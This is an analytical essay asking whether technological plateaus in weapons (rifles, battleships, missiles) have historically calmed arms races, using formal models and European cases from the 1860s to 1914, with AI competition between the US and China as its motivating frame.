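# Do capability plateaus defuse arms races? Historical cases and lessons for AI competition

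## What is an arms race, and what would count as a capability plateau?

An arms race is a peacetime competition in which two states or coalitions build up military strength in response to each other. *Arms Race*, an encyclopedia entry by Downs, Moran and others (2018), dates the phrase to the 1850s. The best-known examples are the battleship race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. States in a race commonly fear that the rival's next advance will settle the contest, which raises the question of what they do when advances stop. Infantry rifles, battleships, combat aircraft and long-range missiles all improved quickly for some decades and then more slowly. How the powers responded to these slowdowns bears on the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI), where improvement may also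 slow, by itself or because governments choose to slow it.

### What makes a build-up a race

*Arms Races*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), gives a still useful definition of a race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalition of states" that grows out of conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The word "competitive" excludes weapons a government buys to help its shipyards, to reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs a certain force whatever anyone else does. Huntington therefore does not count the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently had nothing to do with any other navy. Britain sized its battle fleet against its rivals' fleets but its cruiser force by the needs of the empire, so only the battle fleet could be part of a race.

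Ordinary modernisation is harder to distinguish from an arms race, because two navies that buy the same new ship in the same year can appear to be racing even if neither is watching the other. Many navies expanded in the early 1890s. Daniel Moran, who wrote the naval part of *Arms Race*, thinks most of them did so because admirals had finally worked out what a modern warship should be, and calls the result less a race than "a festival of competitive modernization". The reasons governments gave are better evidence. The preamble to the German army bill of 1880, which added 25,000 men, cited military reforms abroad. But stated reasons also need care, since a foreign threat is a convenient argument for a minister who wants a larger army anyway. In 1887 Bismarck used French agitation for a bigger army to get his own expansion through.

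Older theories explained arms races almost entirely by reaction. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, they treated a race as a chain of action and reaction that starts from a real or perceived threat. In the classic version, a mathematical model by Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1960, each side's increase in arms depends on the other side's increase in the period before. If the responses are mild enough, arms grow at a steady rate; if they are too strong, growth accelerates until neither side can sustain it, and war follows. The basic model has no term for the quality of weapons, so its predictions would be the same if weapons stopped improving.

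Arms races can be quantitative or qualitative, and most are some of both. In a quantitative race, rivals try to have more of an existing kind of force, as France and Germany did between 1871 and 1914 when they competed in the number of trained men they could field. In a qualitative race, they try to replace existing weapons with better or new kinds, as France did in the 1850s when it turned to steam battleships and then ironclads to escape Britain's lead in wooden sailing ships. Huntington argued that the two kinds tend to end differently, so it matters whether a plateau turns one into the other.

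### The fear behind a race

States in an arms race fear that the other side will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it defeat or coerce them without unacceptable losses. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes advocates of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, who thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got it first.

Governments can fear a rival's breakthrough far more than the facts justify. From 1945 to 1949 the United States alone had the atomic bomb, about as large a qualitative lead as one great power has ever held over another. Yet *Arms Race* recounts that American hopes of the bomb making Moscow more conciliatory soon came to nothing, because Stalin thought troops on the ground would decide who had influence in Europe and Asia, and he pressed on with his own bomb. Huntington went further and wrote that fear of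 a rival's breakthrough had "virtually no basis in recent experience", because rival laboratories tend to reach the same result at about the same time. He may have been right about breakthroughs, but governments still paid for weapons because they feared them, and a plateau that left the fear in place would not have done much to calm them.

The fear does not require an aggressor either. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Jervis uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid a neighbour's coast and cut off its trade. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while a superior British fleet would bring Britain no nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls that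 half correct, because the Royal Navy could threaten Germany's colonies and trade, and the Germans knew it.

Huntington thought war grew more likely just before the crossover point, when a state that was behind overtakes the one that was ahead. The state about to lose its lead may prefer a preventive war, one started now because it expects the balance of power to be worse later. He saw Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as partly preventive, because an American building programme begun in 1939 was going to end Japan's naval superiority in the western Pacific.

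### How a technology levels off

The usual picture of a maturing technology is the S-curve, which the management consultant Richard Foster made popular. It plots performance against research effort. Performance rises slowly at first, while engineers experiment and fail, then climbs steeply, and then flattens as the design nears some physical limit. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list the power of the wind as the limit for sailing ships and transmission capacity as the limit for copper wire. Each limit applies only to that design, so a different design for the same job, such as the steamship, starts a new curve.

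The curve's horizontal axis is effort, not time, so a technology on the flat part can keep improving every year if somebody spends enough, and one on the steep part can stall if the money runs out. The vertical axis is whatever measure the analyst picks. A fighter aircraft may stop getting faster while its radar gets much better, so for comparing arms races, a capability plateau means a period in which the best available version of a technology stops improving much in the respects that matter militarily.

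The same slides warn that the S-curve is "not a magic forecasting tool". The lower half of an S looks much like growth with no ceiling, and a flat stretch may not be the top. The marketing scholars Sood and Tellis found that technologies tend to stand still for long periods and then improve in spurts. Their example is gas-discharge lighting, which stagnated, fell behind the rival arc-discharge technology, and then leapt ahead again after almost 20 years. So although a historian can date a plateau with some confidence, the ministers and admirals who lived through it mostly had to decide what to build without knowing whether or when the next leap would come.

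### Four things that go by the name of plateau

**A physical limit on performance** is the plainest case. Huntington observes that the sailing warship of 1850 was not fundamentally different from that of 1650. A well-maintained warship had a useful fighting life of about half a century. Moran argues that a naval arms race would have been meaningless under these conditions, because a rival that outspent Britain for several years would have gained little on a fleet built up over generations. The calm was limited to shipbuilding, since European states fought each other repeatedly in those two centuries and, by Huntington's account, competed for bullion and later for territory and colonies.

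**Performance that still rises but adds little military value** is harder to spot, because speed or range keeps improving. The British writer Mary Kaldor called weapons that follow this pattern "baroque". According to The New York Review of Books' summary of her argument, they result from endlessly refining designs that stay fundamentally the same, at ever higher cost and for ever smaller returns. American military aircraft had come to cost roughly a hundred times as much as their counterparts 35 years earlier, and warships fifteen to twenty times as much, though their missions were much like those of the Second World War.

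Nuclear weapons reached the same sort of plateau for a different reason, a shortage of targets. According to Pentagon estimates in an *Editorial Note* from the U.S. State Department, 100 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union in a retaliatory strike would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Another 100 would raise those shares only to 21 and 72 percent. These estimates are for more warheads, not better ones, but better warheads would face the same shortage if the targets were cities and factories. Accuracy still matters a lot against missile silos, so whether a weapon has reached this sort of plateau depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

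**A leader can stall while others catch up** even if the technology has not reached a limit. The Royal Navy kept building wooden battleships until 1860, after France had begun laying down ironclads. By May 1861, France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction, and Britain had seven. A leader may also stall deliberately. Blanken and Lepore (2011), in *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology*, model a contest in which each state can introduce a new technology, copy its rival's or withdraw. They find that a state with a large lead should sometimes hold back its new weapons and release them only to trump a rival's effort. An observer who sees no new weapons from the leader cannot easily tell whether the technology has reached a limit or the leader is complacent or concealing its progress, and these call for very different responses.

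**A ceiling set by agreement** stops or limits a weapon that engineers could still improve or multiply. In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan and others limited their battleships. In Huntington's view, such agreements seldom disarm anyone; they restrict one part of the competition and shift it to others. Unlike a physical limit such as the power of the wind, they also last only as long as the parties want them to. Japan accepted an inferior ratio until 1934, when the groups then in control decided that it no longer suited their ambitions.

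### What can happen next

The competition may subside, with both spending and fear falling. Something like this happened between Britain and France after 1866, when the French gave up challenging a British lead of about three to two. Until 1884, British naval spending stayed between £9.5 million and £10.5 million in most years, and French spending between £6.5 million and £7.5 million. But Moran describes the thirty years to the mid-1880s as a time of chaotic technological advance in warship design, so a calm period does not prove that a plateau caused it.

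A second possibility is that states start competing on numbers. Once experts agree on what a good battleship looks like, anyone can count them. Earlier British governments had relied on professional judgement to assess naval strength, but the naval programme of 1889 counted capital ships "of the newest type". *Arms Race* links this change directly to the new agreement about design. The programme provided for ten new battleships in five years and was meant to discourage rivals, but France announced a programme of similar scale in 1891, and Russia also laid down more battleships.

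Another possibility is displacement, in which competition moves from a matured or restricted weapon to another weapon, domain or measure of strength. Germany, for example, turned to building a navy when its race with France in land forces slackened in the mid-1890s, then went back to its army when the naval race slackened in 1912. The first move also changed its main opponent from France to Britain.

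Finally, the rivals may keep much the same weapons and compete in readiness and war plans, each trying to mobilise faster, put its forces closer to the border and be able to strike first. At the Hague Conference of 1899, Russia proposed a five-year halt to increases in military budgets. The Germans replied that a halt would not stop Russia from building railways to its western frontier, and that those railways would threaten Germany more than extra soldiers would.

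These outcomes can overlap. For example, a government can count battleships and lay railway track in the same year. None of them determines whether the rivalry continues. In the foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023), a history of the Anglo-German naval race, Phillip Karber points out that Britain won the battleship competition but still ended up at war with Germany.

### The test for each weapon

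Four questions make the rifle, the battleship, the aircraft and the missile comparable.

1. When did the weapon mature, and by what measure? The date has to come from the weapon's performance or its military value. Anyone who dates the plateau by the moment when the race went quiet has assumed the answer.

2. What happened to spending, and to fear of a decisive advantage, before and after that date? The two need separate evidence. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, just as ironclads were replacing the wooden fleet, so a smaller budget need not mean a slower technology. Fear shows up in war scares, in emergency orders and in intelligence estimates. In 1914 the Germans credited the French army with 121,000 more men than their own, while the French credited the German army with 134,000 more than theirs.

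3. Where did the money go? If it went back to taxpayers or to civilian uses, the race probably subsided. If the total held steady while one weapon's share shrank, displacement is the better guess.

4. What else changed at the time? Britain's naval race with France and Russia ended after it had built a lead in battleships beyond their combined reach, which might suggest that the losers gave up. But both went on expanding their fleets for another ten years, and Moran credits the end of the contest to the agreements of 1904 and 1907, which settled the colonial quarrels that had given it a purpose.

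## Why might a plateau calm a race, and why might it make one worse?

The argument that a plateau calms a race has four premises. First, once a weapon that two rivals both rely on stops improving, neither has to fear that the other will field a much better version. Second, the state that was behind in quality can catch up, because the design it is copying no longer changes. Third, when both own much the same weapon, each can judge the balance by counting, which it could not do while one new ship might be worth two or three old ones. Fourth, agreements become easier to verify, because inspectors can count ships or missiles more easily than they can check progress in a laboratory.

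Huntington agreed in part. He thought governments could control the number of weapons much better than the course of science, so successful arms agreements generally limit numbers. But he believed that a race to build more weapons was more dangerous than a race to develop new ones, and that a steady supply of new weapons could help keep the peace.

### A marathon or a series of sprints

Huntington compares a purely quantitative race to a marathon of unknown length, which ends when one or both runners collapse or when the one about to fall behind shoots the other. He says a qualitative race is more like a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line.

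In the naval race between Britain and France in the 1850s and 1860s, new types of warship twice let France catch up, because each made part of Britain's existing fleet less useful. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line, the battleships of their day, and France had 45. France concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. Britain then used its larger industry to pull ahead, and by 1861 it had 53 steam battleships afloat to France's 35. By then France had started on ironclads, in which it matched or led Britain until 1865. Huntington concluded that the faster weapons improve, the closer two rivals stay to equality, and he thought equality made war less likely. Without new types, the side with more resources and determination builds up a lead that it rarely loses.

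He also thought that a race in numbers was harder on the public than a qualitative race. The main question in a race in numbers is "How much?", and every year governments take more money and men out of civilian life. To keep people willing, they stir up hostility towards the rival, until the cost and tension of going on seem worse than the risk of war. In a qualitative race the question is "How soon?" New weapons compete with old ones for much the same budget, and scientists and specialised firms do most of the work.

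The evidence that new weapons are cheap is mixed. Huntington pointed out that American military budgets fell at first as nuclear weapons came into service between 1953 and 1956, but the Korean War ended in July 1953, so they would probably have fallen anyway. He also cited the drop in British naval spending during the change to ironclads, but that drop is measured from 1859, a year of invasion panic. His third example is stronger. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, as Britain introduced a new type of battleship, the dreadnought. But Kaldor described a hundredfold rise in the cost of American military aircraft, which suggests that a long qualitative race can become very expensive too.

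A heavy burden can also push rivals to agree. In August 1901 Chile's president told the American minister that the arms race with Argentina was beyond his country's means, and that it must "either make use of her armaments or reduce them". The next year the two countries limited their navies and sent their boundary disputes to arbitration. This is consistent with Huntington's conclusion that a quantitative race is more likely than a qualitative one to come to a definite end, whether in war, agreement or victory for one side. If a plateau turns a race in quality into a race in numbers, it should make all three endings more likely, including the two that avoid war.

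Huntington's most worrying claim is that when a power stops innovating in the middle of a qualitative race and multiplies the weapons it already has, this is "a fairly clear sign" that it means to go to war soon. The Federation of American Scientists, which reprinted his essay in 1987, offered a reason in an editorial note. A government that expects war soon needs large numbers of existing weapons, while one that expects years of peace can invest in research on weapons that are decades away.

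That reason also weakens his theory. If governments build up numbers because they already expect a war, then races in numbers may come before wars without causing them. At a plateau, a buildup is also no longer a clear sign that a government expects war. When no better weapon is available, a state that only wants to keep up has to buy more of the old kind, so it looks exactly like a state preparing to attack. Its rival may wrongly conclude that an attack is coming and prepare for war itself.

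Huntington applied the same reasoning to arms control in 1958. He argued that an agreement to limit numbers makes war less likely by pushing competition into quality, and that an agreement to stop innovation does the reverse. He thought a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles "might well be disastrous" if it set off a race in aircraft and bases instead.

### How well the premises hold

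Huntington believed that rivals usually reach the same invention at about the same time. If so, breakthroughs were never much of a danger, and a plateau does little good by preventing them. He had some good evidence, since the Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one, and the Soviet hydrogen bomb came only ten months after its American counterpart. A new weapon also takes years to go from design to service, and word of it leaks out in the meantime.

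But his own account of the ironclads weakens his argument. France had parity or better for about five years, and he quotes a military historian who thought the change "might have been epoch-making" if it had lasted longer or the two countries had gone to war. Even a temporary lead can decide a war. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, made a similar point in his comments on the 1987 reprint: a determined government that got ahead might take risks before the other side caught up. So fear of a breakthrough was partly justified, and a plateau would remove a real danger.

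A plateau would not remove the fear of being outnumbered, which has caused scares that did not depend on a new invention. In 1909 Britain ordered four extra battleships because it suspected that Germany was building faster than it had announced. In 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force an extra $900 million, influenced by reports on Soviet aircraft production that later looked considerably exaggerated.

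Laggards do catch up in the quality of their weapons. Before the First World War, private firms sold arms to any interested state, and the great powers' weapons looked strikingly alike as a result. But equally good weapons do not make equal forces. Parity can come from a plateau in the calming argument and from innovation in Huntington's theory because a plateau evens out the quality of weapons, while innovation devalues the larger stockpile. Which effect matters more depends on the rivals' resources. If they are about equally rich, equal weapons should bring them close to parity. If one can easily outbuild the other, a plateau deprives the poorer state of innovation, its best means of compensating.

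The worst case may be a leader that has better weapons but a smaller industry than its rival. Its lead in quality makes up for its lower output, and when that lead disappears, the rival is close to overtaking it, which is when Huntington expected preventive war to be tempting.

Visible parity can help when it corrects an exaggerated fear. Yet Huntington regarded good information as a precondition of arms races. Before the nineteenth century, a government often had only a vague idea of its rivals' military programmes, so it could not match them. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a formal model in which states race to deploy a powerful new military technology that may cause a disaster for everyone, and each can go faster by taking less care over safety. They find that learning about a rival's capability lowers the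 risk if the states turn out to be far apart, but raises it if they turn out to be close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. By this account, a plateau on which small leads stopped mattering would be safer, even if the states were level. The approach to a plateau could be more dangerous than the plateau itself, because the gap is closing while a small lead still matters.

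Rivals may not want an arms limit even if inspectors can verify it. The stronger side likes to freeze the balance when its lead is greatest. Between 1905 and 1912, Britain made nearly all the proposals for an Anglo-German naval agreement, and the Germans suspected Britain of wanting competition "to cease at the moment of its own greatest preponderance".

One side may also not want a plateau. Gray (1982) argued in *Understanding the Arms Race* that American officials entered the arms talks of the 1970s assuming that both superpowers hoped to "negotiate a plateau in weaponry", but that only the United States did. Gray was a hawkish critic of those talks, and he inferred Soviet aims largely from the forces the Soviet Union built. He also thought that Soviet programmes depended on five-year plans and the general level of American effort, and very little on individual American weapons. If he was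 right, Moscow would have built much the same forces even if one American weapon had stopped improving.

### Two equations for a race

A simple model makes it easier to see what a plateau would have to change. Richardson described a race between two states with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms and t is time, so dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms, where k is the strength of that reaction. The term −ax is the restraining effect of its own arms, which Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, explained as the objection to their cost; a is often called the fatigue coefficient. The constant g represents grievances unrelated to arms, such as resentment of a treaty, and is negative if the state is well disposed towards its rival.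 In the second equation, l, b and h are the other state's equivalents of k, a and g.

Suppose the two states are identical, so that k = l, a = b and g = h. Arms stop growing when kx − ax + g = 0, which gives x = g/(a − k). Arms settle at this level only if fatigue (a) is stronger than reaction (k). If k is at least as large as a, and the states have any grievance (g), arms grow without limit.

With a = 0.5, k = 0.4 and g = 2, in arbitrary units, two states that have 10 units of arms each will add to them at a rate of 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 unit a year. Growth stops when each has 20 units, since 8 − 10 + 2 = 0. If a plateau halves k to 0.2, because neither state has to react so sharply to a rival that can no longer surprise it, each state's arms settle near 6.7 units. Even if the states stopped reacting to each other altogether, each would keep 4 units because the grievance remains.

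| With a = 0.5 | k | g | Arms settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plateau | 0.4 | 2 | 20 |
| Reaction halves | 0.2 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Reaction disappears | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Grievance halves, reaction unchanged | 0.4 | 1 | 10 |
| Reaction grows slightly | 0.45 | 2 | 40 |
| Reaction equals fatigue | 0.5 | 2 | no limit |

In these terms, the calming argument is that a plateau lowers k. By Huntington's argument, it may instead raise k, since states that can count each other's weapons may match them more closely. We can't tell from the equations which is right, but they show that even a small rise in k, from 0.4 to 0.45, doubles the final level of arms. Settling a political quarrel lowers that level without any change in technology, as the row with half the grievance shows.

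The model leaves out a good deal. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, observes that x can stand for the number of warheads or the accuracy of missiles. It can hardly stand for both at once, so the equations cannot describe a race that switches from better weapons to more of them, or from one weapon to another. They also omit budget limits and third states, although three states may be unstable together even when each pair is stable. Most importantly, nobody in the model makes choices, including the choice to attack. Richardson called this sort of treatment a caricature. The version he published in 1939 has extra terms for "submissiveness", because a state builds arms partly to overawe its enemies, and a state that falls far enough behind may give up.

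Smith also reports limited evidence that stable equations of this kind describe real military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to fit them between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern apparently broke down around the time they went nuclear. Steady growth in two countries' spending is weak evidence that they are reacting to each other, since each country's own arms industry could produce the same growth without a rival.

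### Stopping when one more weapon would not help

*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) builds a model in which states do make choices. In each period, two identical states decide whether to buy one more unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. Arms accumulate and never wear out. An attacker with at least m times as many units as the defender takes over the defender, and an attacker with fewer loses everything. Attack is easy when m is close to 1, while an m of 3 means that the attacker needs a three-to-one advantage.

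If the states value conquest enough and are patient, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. If winning takes at least m times the rival's units, they stop at the first n for which n + 1 is less than m times n, which is the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1). Suppose m is 1.5. At two units each, a state that secretly built a third would have a ratio of 3 to 2, which is just enough to win. At three each, a fourth unit would give it only 4 to 3, so both stop at three. They stop at one unit if m is 3 and at eleven if m is 1.1. As m approaches 1, the number at which they stop grows without limit.

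All the units in this model are equally good, so it describes a weapon that has already reached its plateau. The race ends because each side has so many weapons that one more would not win a war. This is a more reliable reason for calm than the absence of breakthroughs, but both sides must first build up to that stable level, and stopping below it is dangerous.

In many older models, states can agree to keep arms low because a state that is cheated can punish the cheater later. In Fearon's model, the cheated state may not survive to do so, so an agreement cannot hold arms below the stable level. Inspections can lower that level, however, so the model implies that verification matters more than the treaty's ceiling. A "unit" in the model is the amount a state can build before its rival notices and responds, so faster detection reduces the head start a cheater can gain.

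Both states may also prefer to fight immediately, at even odds, if building up to the stable level of arms is expensive enough. This becomes more likely as attack gets easier, because the stable level is then higher. Upkeep costs, which the basic model ignores, give them another reason to fight, since the winner would no longer need so many arms. Fearon thus reaches, by different reasoning, Huntington's worry that the burden of an arms race can itself lead to war. A plateau does not lift that burden unless the stockpile shrinks, because mature weapons still need crews and repairs.

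The results change again when the states want different things. Fearon pairs a "greedy" state, which values conquest for its own sake, with one that only wants to be safe. In his five numerical examples, at least 97 percent of races end peacefully after the safety-seeking state builds and the greedy one does not. In a small minority both build, and war can then be much more likely. In one example the chance of war from that point is 46 percent, because the safety-seeking state is more inclined to gamble that its rival will stop. Huntington thought the danger of war usually faded as a race went on, but in these examples it grows.

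*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states fare worst when attack has a middling advantage, rather than when attack is easiest. With a middling advantage, states need large forces to deter each other, and the wars that do break out are larger and longer. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be quick and less costly. A weapon might plateau at any of these points, so the effect of a plateau depends partly on how much the weapon favors attack when it stops improving.

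### When racing is the right policy

The political scientist Charles Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that arming is a state's best policy when its situation requires more arms, even if the build-up provokes a war. Arms races make war unnecessarily likely when a state arms without needing to and so makes itself less safe.

Power is one of the deciding conditions, since a richer state is more likely to win a race. In George Washington University's GW Research (2012), Glaser called it "a grave mistake" to consider only power, because the ease of defence matters too. Distance makes a country harder to attack, especially across water, and nuclear weapons let a state deter a much richer enemy by threatening to retaliate. The rival's motives also matter. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it. An insecure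 state is harder to deal with because of the security dilemma.

A plateau therefore makes racing less sensible only if it changes one of these conditions. Suppose each new generation of bombers had threatened to get past a country's air defences. Once bombers stop improving, the defences become more dependable, and a government that keeps expanding its forces out of habit, or to keep its factories busy, is in the kind of race that Glaser considers avoidable. But if the mature weapon already makes attack easy, a state that stops building while a greedy rival continues makes the opposite mistake of arming too little.

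### A leader that chooses to stand still

All these arguments depend on the plateau being real. Blanken and Lepore find that a leader may hold back new weapons, which is a reason to doubt that it is. A new weapon makes the leader stronger today, but the follower can learn from it what works and copy it. If the leader is already far ahead, the extra strength adds little to its security, while copying may later erase a good part of its lead. Holding back therefore suits a leader that is patient enough to care about that later loss.

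The editors of the 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay quote the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who compared the leader in an arms race to a skier who breaks the trail for the one behind. The Royal Navy, the leader in the nineteenth century, avoided introducing anything that would make its existing ships obsolete, but stood ready to outbuild any country that did. It dropped this policy in the next century when it built the *Dreadnought*. *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (Blanken, 2017) proposed that the United States likewise go slowly with new military technology, to avoid helping dangerous rivals rise.

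A follower that mistakes such a pause for a technical limit may relax, which suits the leader. But a follower that suspects the leader is holding back a more advanced capability has as much reason to fear a breakthrough as before, and less information about when it might come. A deliberate pause therefore does not satisfy the main premise of the calming argument, even though an outsider would see the same weapons in service year after year.

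Whether the policy works also depends on how followers learn. If they learn mainly by watching the leader, holding back protects the lead. If Huntington was right that separate laboratories tend to find the same answer at about the same time, the follower will make the advance anyway, and the leader will have given up its head start for little benefit. The Royal Navy's caution over ironclads left it level with France or behind it for about five years. Britain had the industry to recover, and France did not attack in the meantime.

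## What did the powers compete over once the infantry rifle matured?

The infantry rifle improved quickly between the 1840s and the 1890s, then changed fairly little until the Second World War. After it matured, the European powers competed mainly over how many trained men they could put into the field and how fast trains could carry them to the frontier. They had also competed over men and railways while the rifle was still improving, so historians have to separate the plateau's effect from what the powers would have done anyway.

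### From the muzzle-loader to the magazine rifle

Small arms changed little in the two centuries before the 1830s, according to the historian David Stevenson in *Before 1914*, the first part of *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016). Most infantrymen carried a smooth-bore musket and loaded it by ramming powder and ball down the barrel from the muzzle. This was slow and hard to do lying down, so soldiers had to expose themselves to reload. The ball also left the barrel without a steady spin, so it soon strayed off course. Rifling, spiral grooves inside the barrel, spins the bullet and keeps it on course for longer, but a bullet tight enough to grip the grooves was slow to force down from the muzzle.

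The Dreyse needle gun, which the Prussian army introduced gradually from 1843, loaded from the rear rather than the muzzle. The soldier pushed a cartridge into the breech and closed it with a bolt, and a long needle pierced the cartridge and set off the charge. He could fire several times as fast as a man with a muzzle-loader and could reload while lying down or behind a wall. But gas leaked from the breech, which reduced the weapon's power. The French Chassepot of 1866 had a better seal and a faster bullet, so French infantry could hit Prussians who were still too far away to return fire effectively.

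Both rifles still had to be reloaded after every shot, and each shot produced a cloud of smoke. The rifles of the late 1880s solved both problems. A magazine held several cartridges, so the soldier could fire again by working the bolt. Smokeless powder removed the cloud that had shown the enemy where a shot came from, and it drove a smaller bullet faster and farther.

France was first with the Lebel in 1886. Germany's Gewehr 88 and Austria-Hungary's Mannlicher followed in 1888, Russia's Mosin in 1891 and Britain's Lee-Enfield in 1895. Germany took two years to answer the Lebel, whereas France had taken more than twenty to answer the needle gun with a breech-loader of its own. France could do little with so short a lead, but it did cause alarm. Stevenson cites a British memorandum of September 1887 on German fears that France was regaining the advantage.

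The plateau began in about 1895, when all these powers had a small-bore magazine rifle with smokeless powder. Some rifles were still better than others. Germany adopted an improved Mauser in 1898, and in March 1914 Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, the chief of the German general staff, listed the lack of a good modern rifle among the French army's weaknesses. But nobody made another advance as large as the one in 1886 for decades, and British and Soviet infantry still carried versions of the Lee-Enfield and the Mosin in the Second World War.

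### 1866–70: the better rifle loses

Stevenson compares three periods in which the continental powers built up their armies against each other. The first began when Prussia defeated Austria in the Seven Weeks War of 1866. Prussia's needle gun, trained manpower and use of railways all contributed to that victory. Trains sped up mobilisation, in which reservists rejoin their units, and concentration, in which the units travel to the area where they will fight. A reform begun in 1860 had also raised the Prussian army's war strength from 532,700 to 615,900.

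The French military estimated that Prussia now had 1.2 million trained men against France's 288,000. Napoleon III wanted to be able to call up every able-bodied man, but legislators objected to the burden on civilians, and many generals preferred a smaller army of long-serving soldiers. The law that legislators finally accepted in 1868 aimed for a mobilised strength of 800,000, and only by 1875. New equipment met less resistance. France issued a million Chassepot rifles and a small number of mitrailleuses, an early type of machine gun.

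Prussia kept the needle gun, which was now out of date, but replaced its artillery with steel breech-loading guns from Krupp, which the French failed to match. It also kept improving its railways. When war came in July 1870, the German states mobilised 1.184 million men, and their troops outnumbered the French two to one in the opening battles.

France had the better rifle, and the Prussians knew it, but France lost the Franco-Prussian War because artillery, numbers and speed counted for more. If rifles had stopped improving in 1865, France would have been worse off, and Prussia would have kept most of the advantages that won it the war.

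Fear of losing a lead still influenced the decision to fight. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, chief of the Prussian general staff, thought it better to fight now than to wait until France had more men and more modern weapons. The French war minister, Edmond Leboeuf, believed that his reforms had made progress and that the legislature would soon cut them back. Leboeuf badly misjudged the military balance. In Stevenson's judgement, Germany's advantage had not significantly eroded by 1870, so France was much further from overtaking it than Moltke feared.

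### 1887–93: new rifles and no war

The second build-up is the best example of a race during rapid improvement in the rifle, because all the main armies bought magazine rifles during it. But Stevenson regards a series of army laws as its main feature. Germany passed such laws in 1887, 1888, 1890 and 1893, and France and Austria-Hungary in 1889. The German army budget doubled between 1886–87 and 1893–94, and the army's peacetime strength rose from 427,000 to 557,000.

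These laws were meant to build up the reserve as well as the standing army. If an army takes 100,000 conscripts a year and keeps them for three years, it has 300,000 men in the ranks and sends 100,000 trained men into the reserve each year. If it takes 150,000 a year and keeps them for two years, it still has 300,000 in the ranks but sends 150,000 into the reserve each year. Parliaments also objected less to short terms than to long ones. Germany cut its standard term to two years and France to three, and both granted fewer exemptions. In France, only half of each year's conscripts had served the full five-year term, but 70 per cent would serve the new three-year term.

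Russia, short of money after its war with Turkey in 1877–78, had to limit its spending on weapons and railways, so it moved troops closer to the frontier instead. Its garrison in Poland grew from 227,000 in 1883 to 610,000 in 1893. The buildup was meant to deter attack, but it greatly alarmed Berlin and Vienna.

The elder Moltke responded as he had before, recommending a preventive war against Russia in 1887. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, with the emperor's support, overruled him and argued that rearmament could keep the peace. A quick victory also looked less likely than in 1870, because France had fortified its eastern border. By 1890 Moltke himself publicly doubted that a war against a major power could still be short.

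The race then slackened. The political movement around General Georges Boulanger, a French war minister who had hinted at a war of revenge, collapsed in 1889. Growth in French military spending slowed in the 1890s because France had reached the limit of what was politically possible given its finances and low birth rate. Russian spending kept rising, but much of the increase went to Asia, and in 1897 Russia and Austria-Hungary agreed to leave the Balkans as they were. By then Germany felt safe enough on land to keep its peacetime army almost the same size while it began building a fleet against Britain.

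Tension fell at about the time the last of the new rifles arrived, but this is only weak evidence that a plateau calms a race. Forts, tired taxpayers and a quieter Balkans account for most of the calm, and none of them depended on the rifle. Having a rifle as good as the Lebel probably did ease the fear that the Lebel had caused.

### 1910–14: men and timetables

The years after 1895 provide a cleaner test, because the infantry's main weapon stayed much the same. For most of the first decade of the twentieth century, army budgets and peacetime troop numbers grew slowly, stood still or fell. The powers did replace their field guns after France introduced a 75-millimetre gun in the late 1890s that absorbed its own recoil and so could fire much faster, but they had largely finished by 1910. The arms race on land then resumed without any comparable new weapon to set it off.

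Nominal defence spending by the six European great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913. Russia's rose from 650 million roubles in 1910 to 962 million in 1913, and Germany's from 1,781 million marks to 2,406 million between 1912 and 1913. These totals include navies, but Stevenson attributes the increase mainly to the armies, since the Anglo-German naval race was losing momentum. Little of the extra money went on new technology. Armies probably spent less than a quarter of their budgets on equipment, bought machine guns only in small numbers, and still spent little on aircraft.

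The Russian army reorganisation of 1910 is the strongest candidate for what started the race. It introduced a territorial mobilisation system that let the army reach war strength sooner. Its architects wanted an army that could operate in any direction, and they even moved the centre of its peacetime deployment back from the Polish frontier. But Berlin and Vienna paid more attention to the faster mobilisation, a good example of the security dilemma.

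Germany and Austria-Hungary then passed army laws in 1912, and Germany passed a much larger one in 1913. France replied by lengthening military service from two years to three. On 7 July 1914, Russia gave final approval to its "Great Programme", a plan to enlarge its army over four years.

Speed mattered most to Germany, which planned to send its main forces against France first and so needed time before Russia could attack in strength. In December 1913 France and Russia agreed on a railway programme that, by 1917–18, would bring Russian divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. The German authorities considered building more railways of their own and forts on the Russian border. None of these projects required an invention. Without the war, the next stage of the race would probably have been much more expensive, and Stevenson expects most of the money would have gone into railways,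 concrete and established types of gun.

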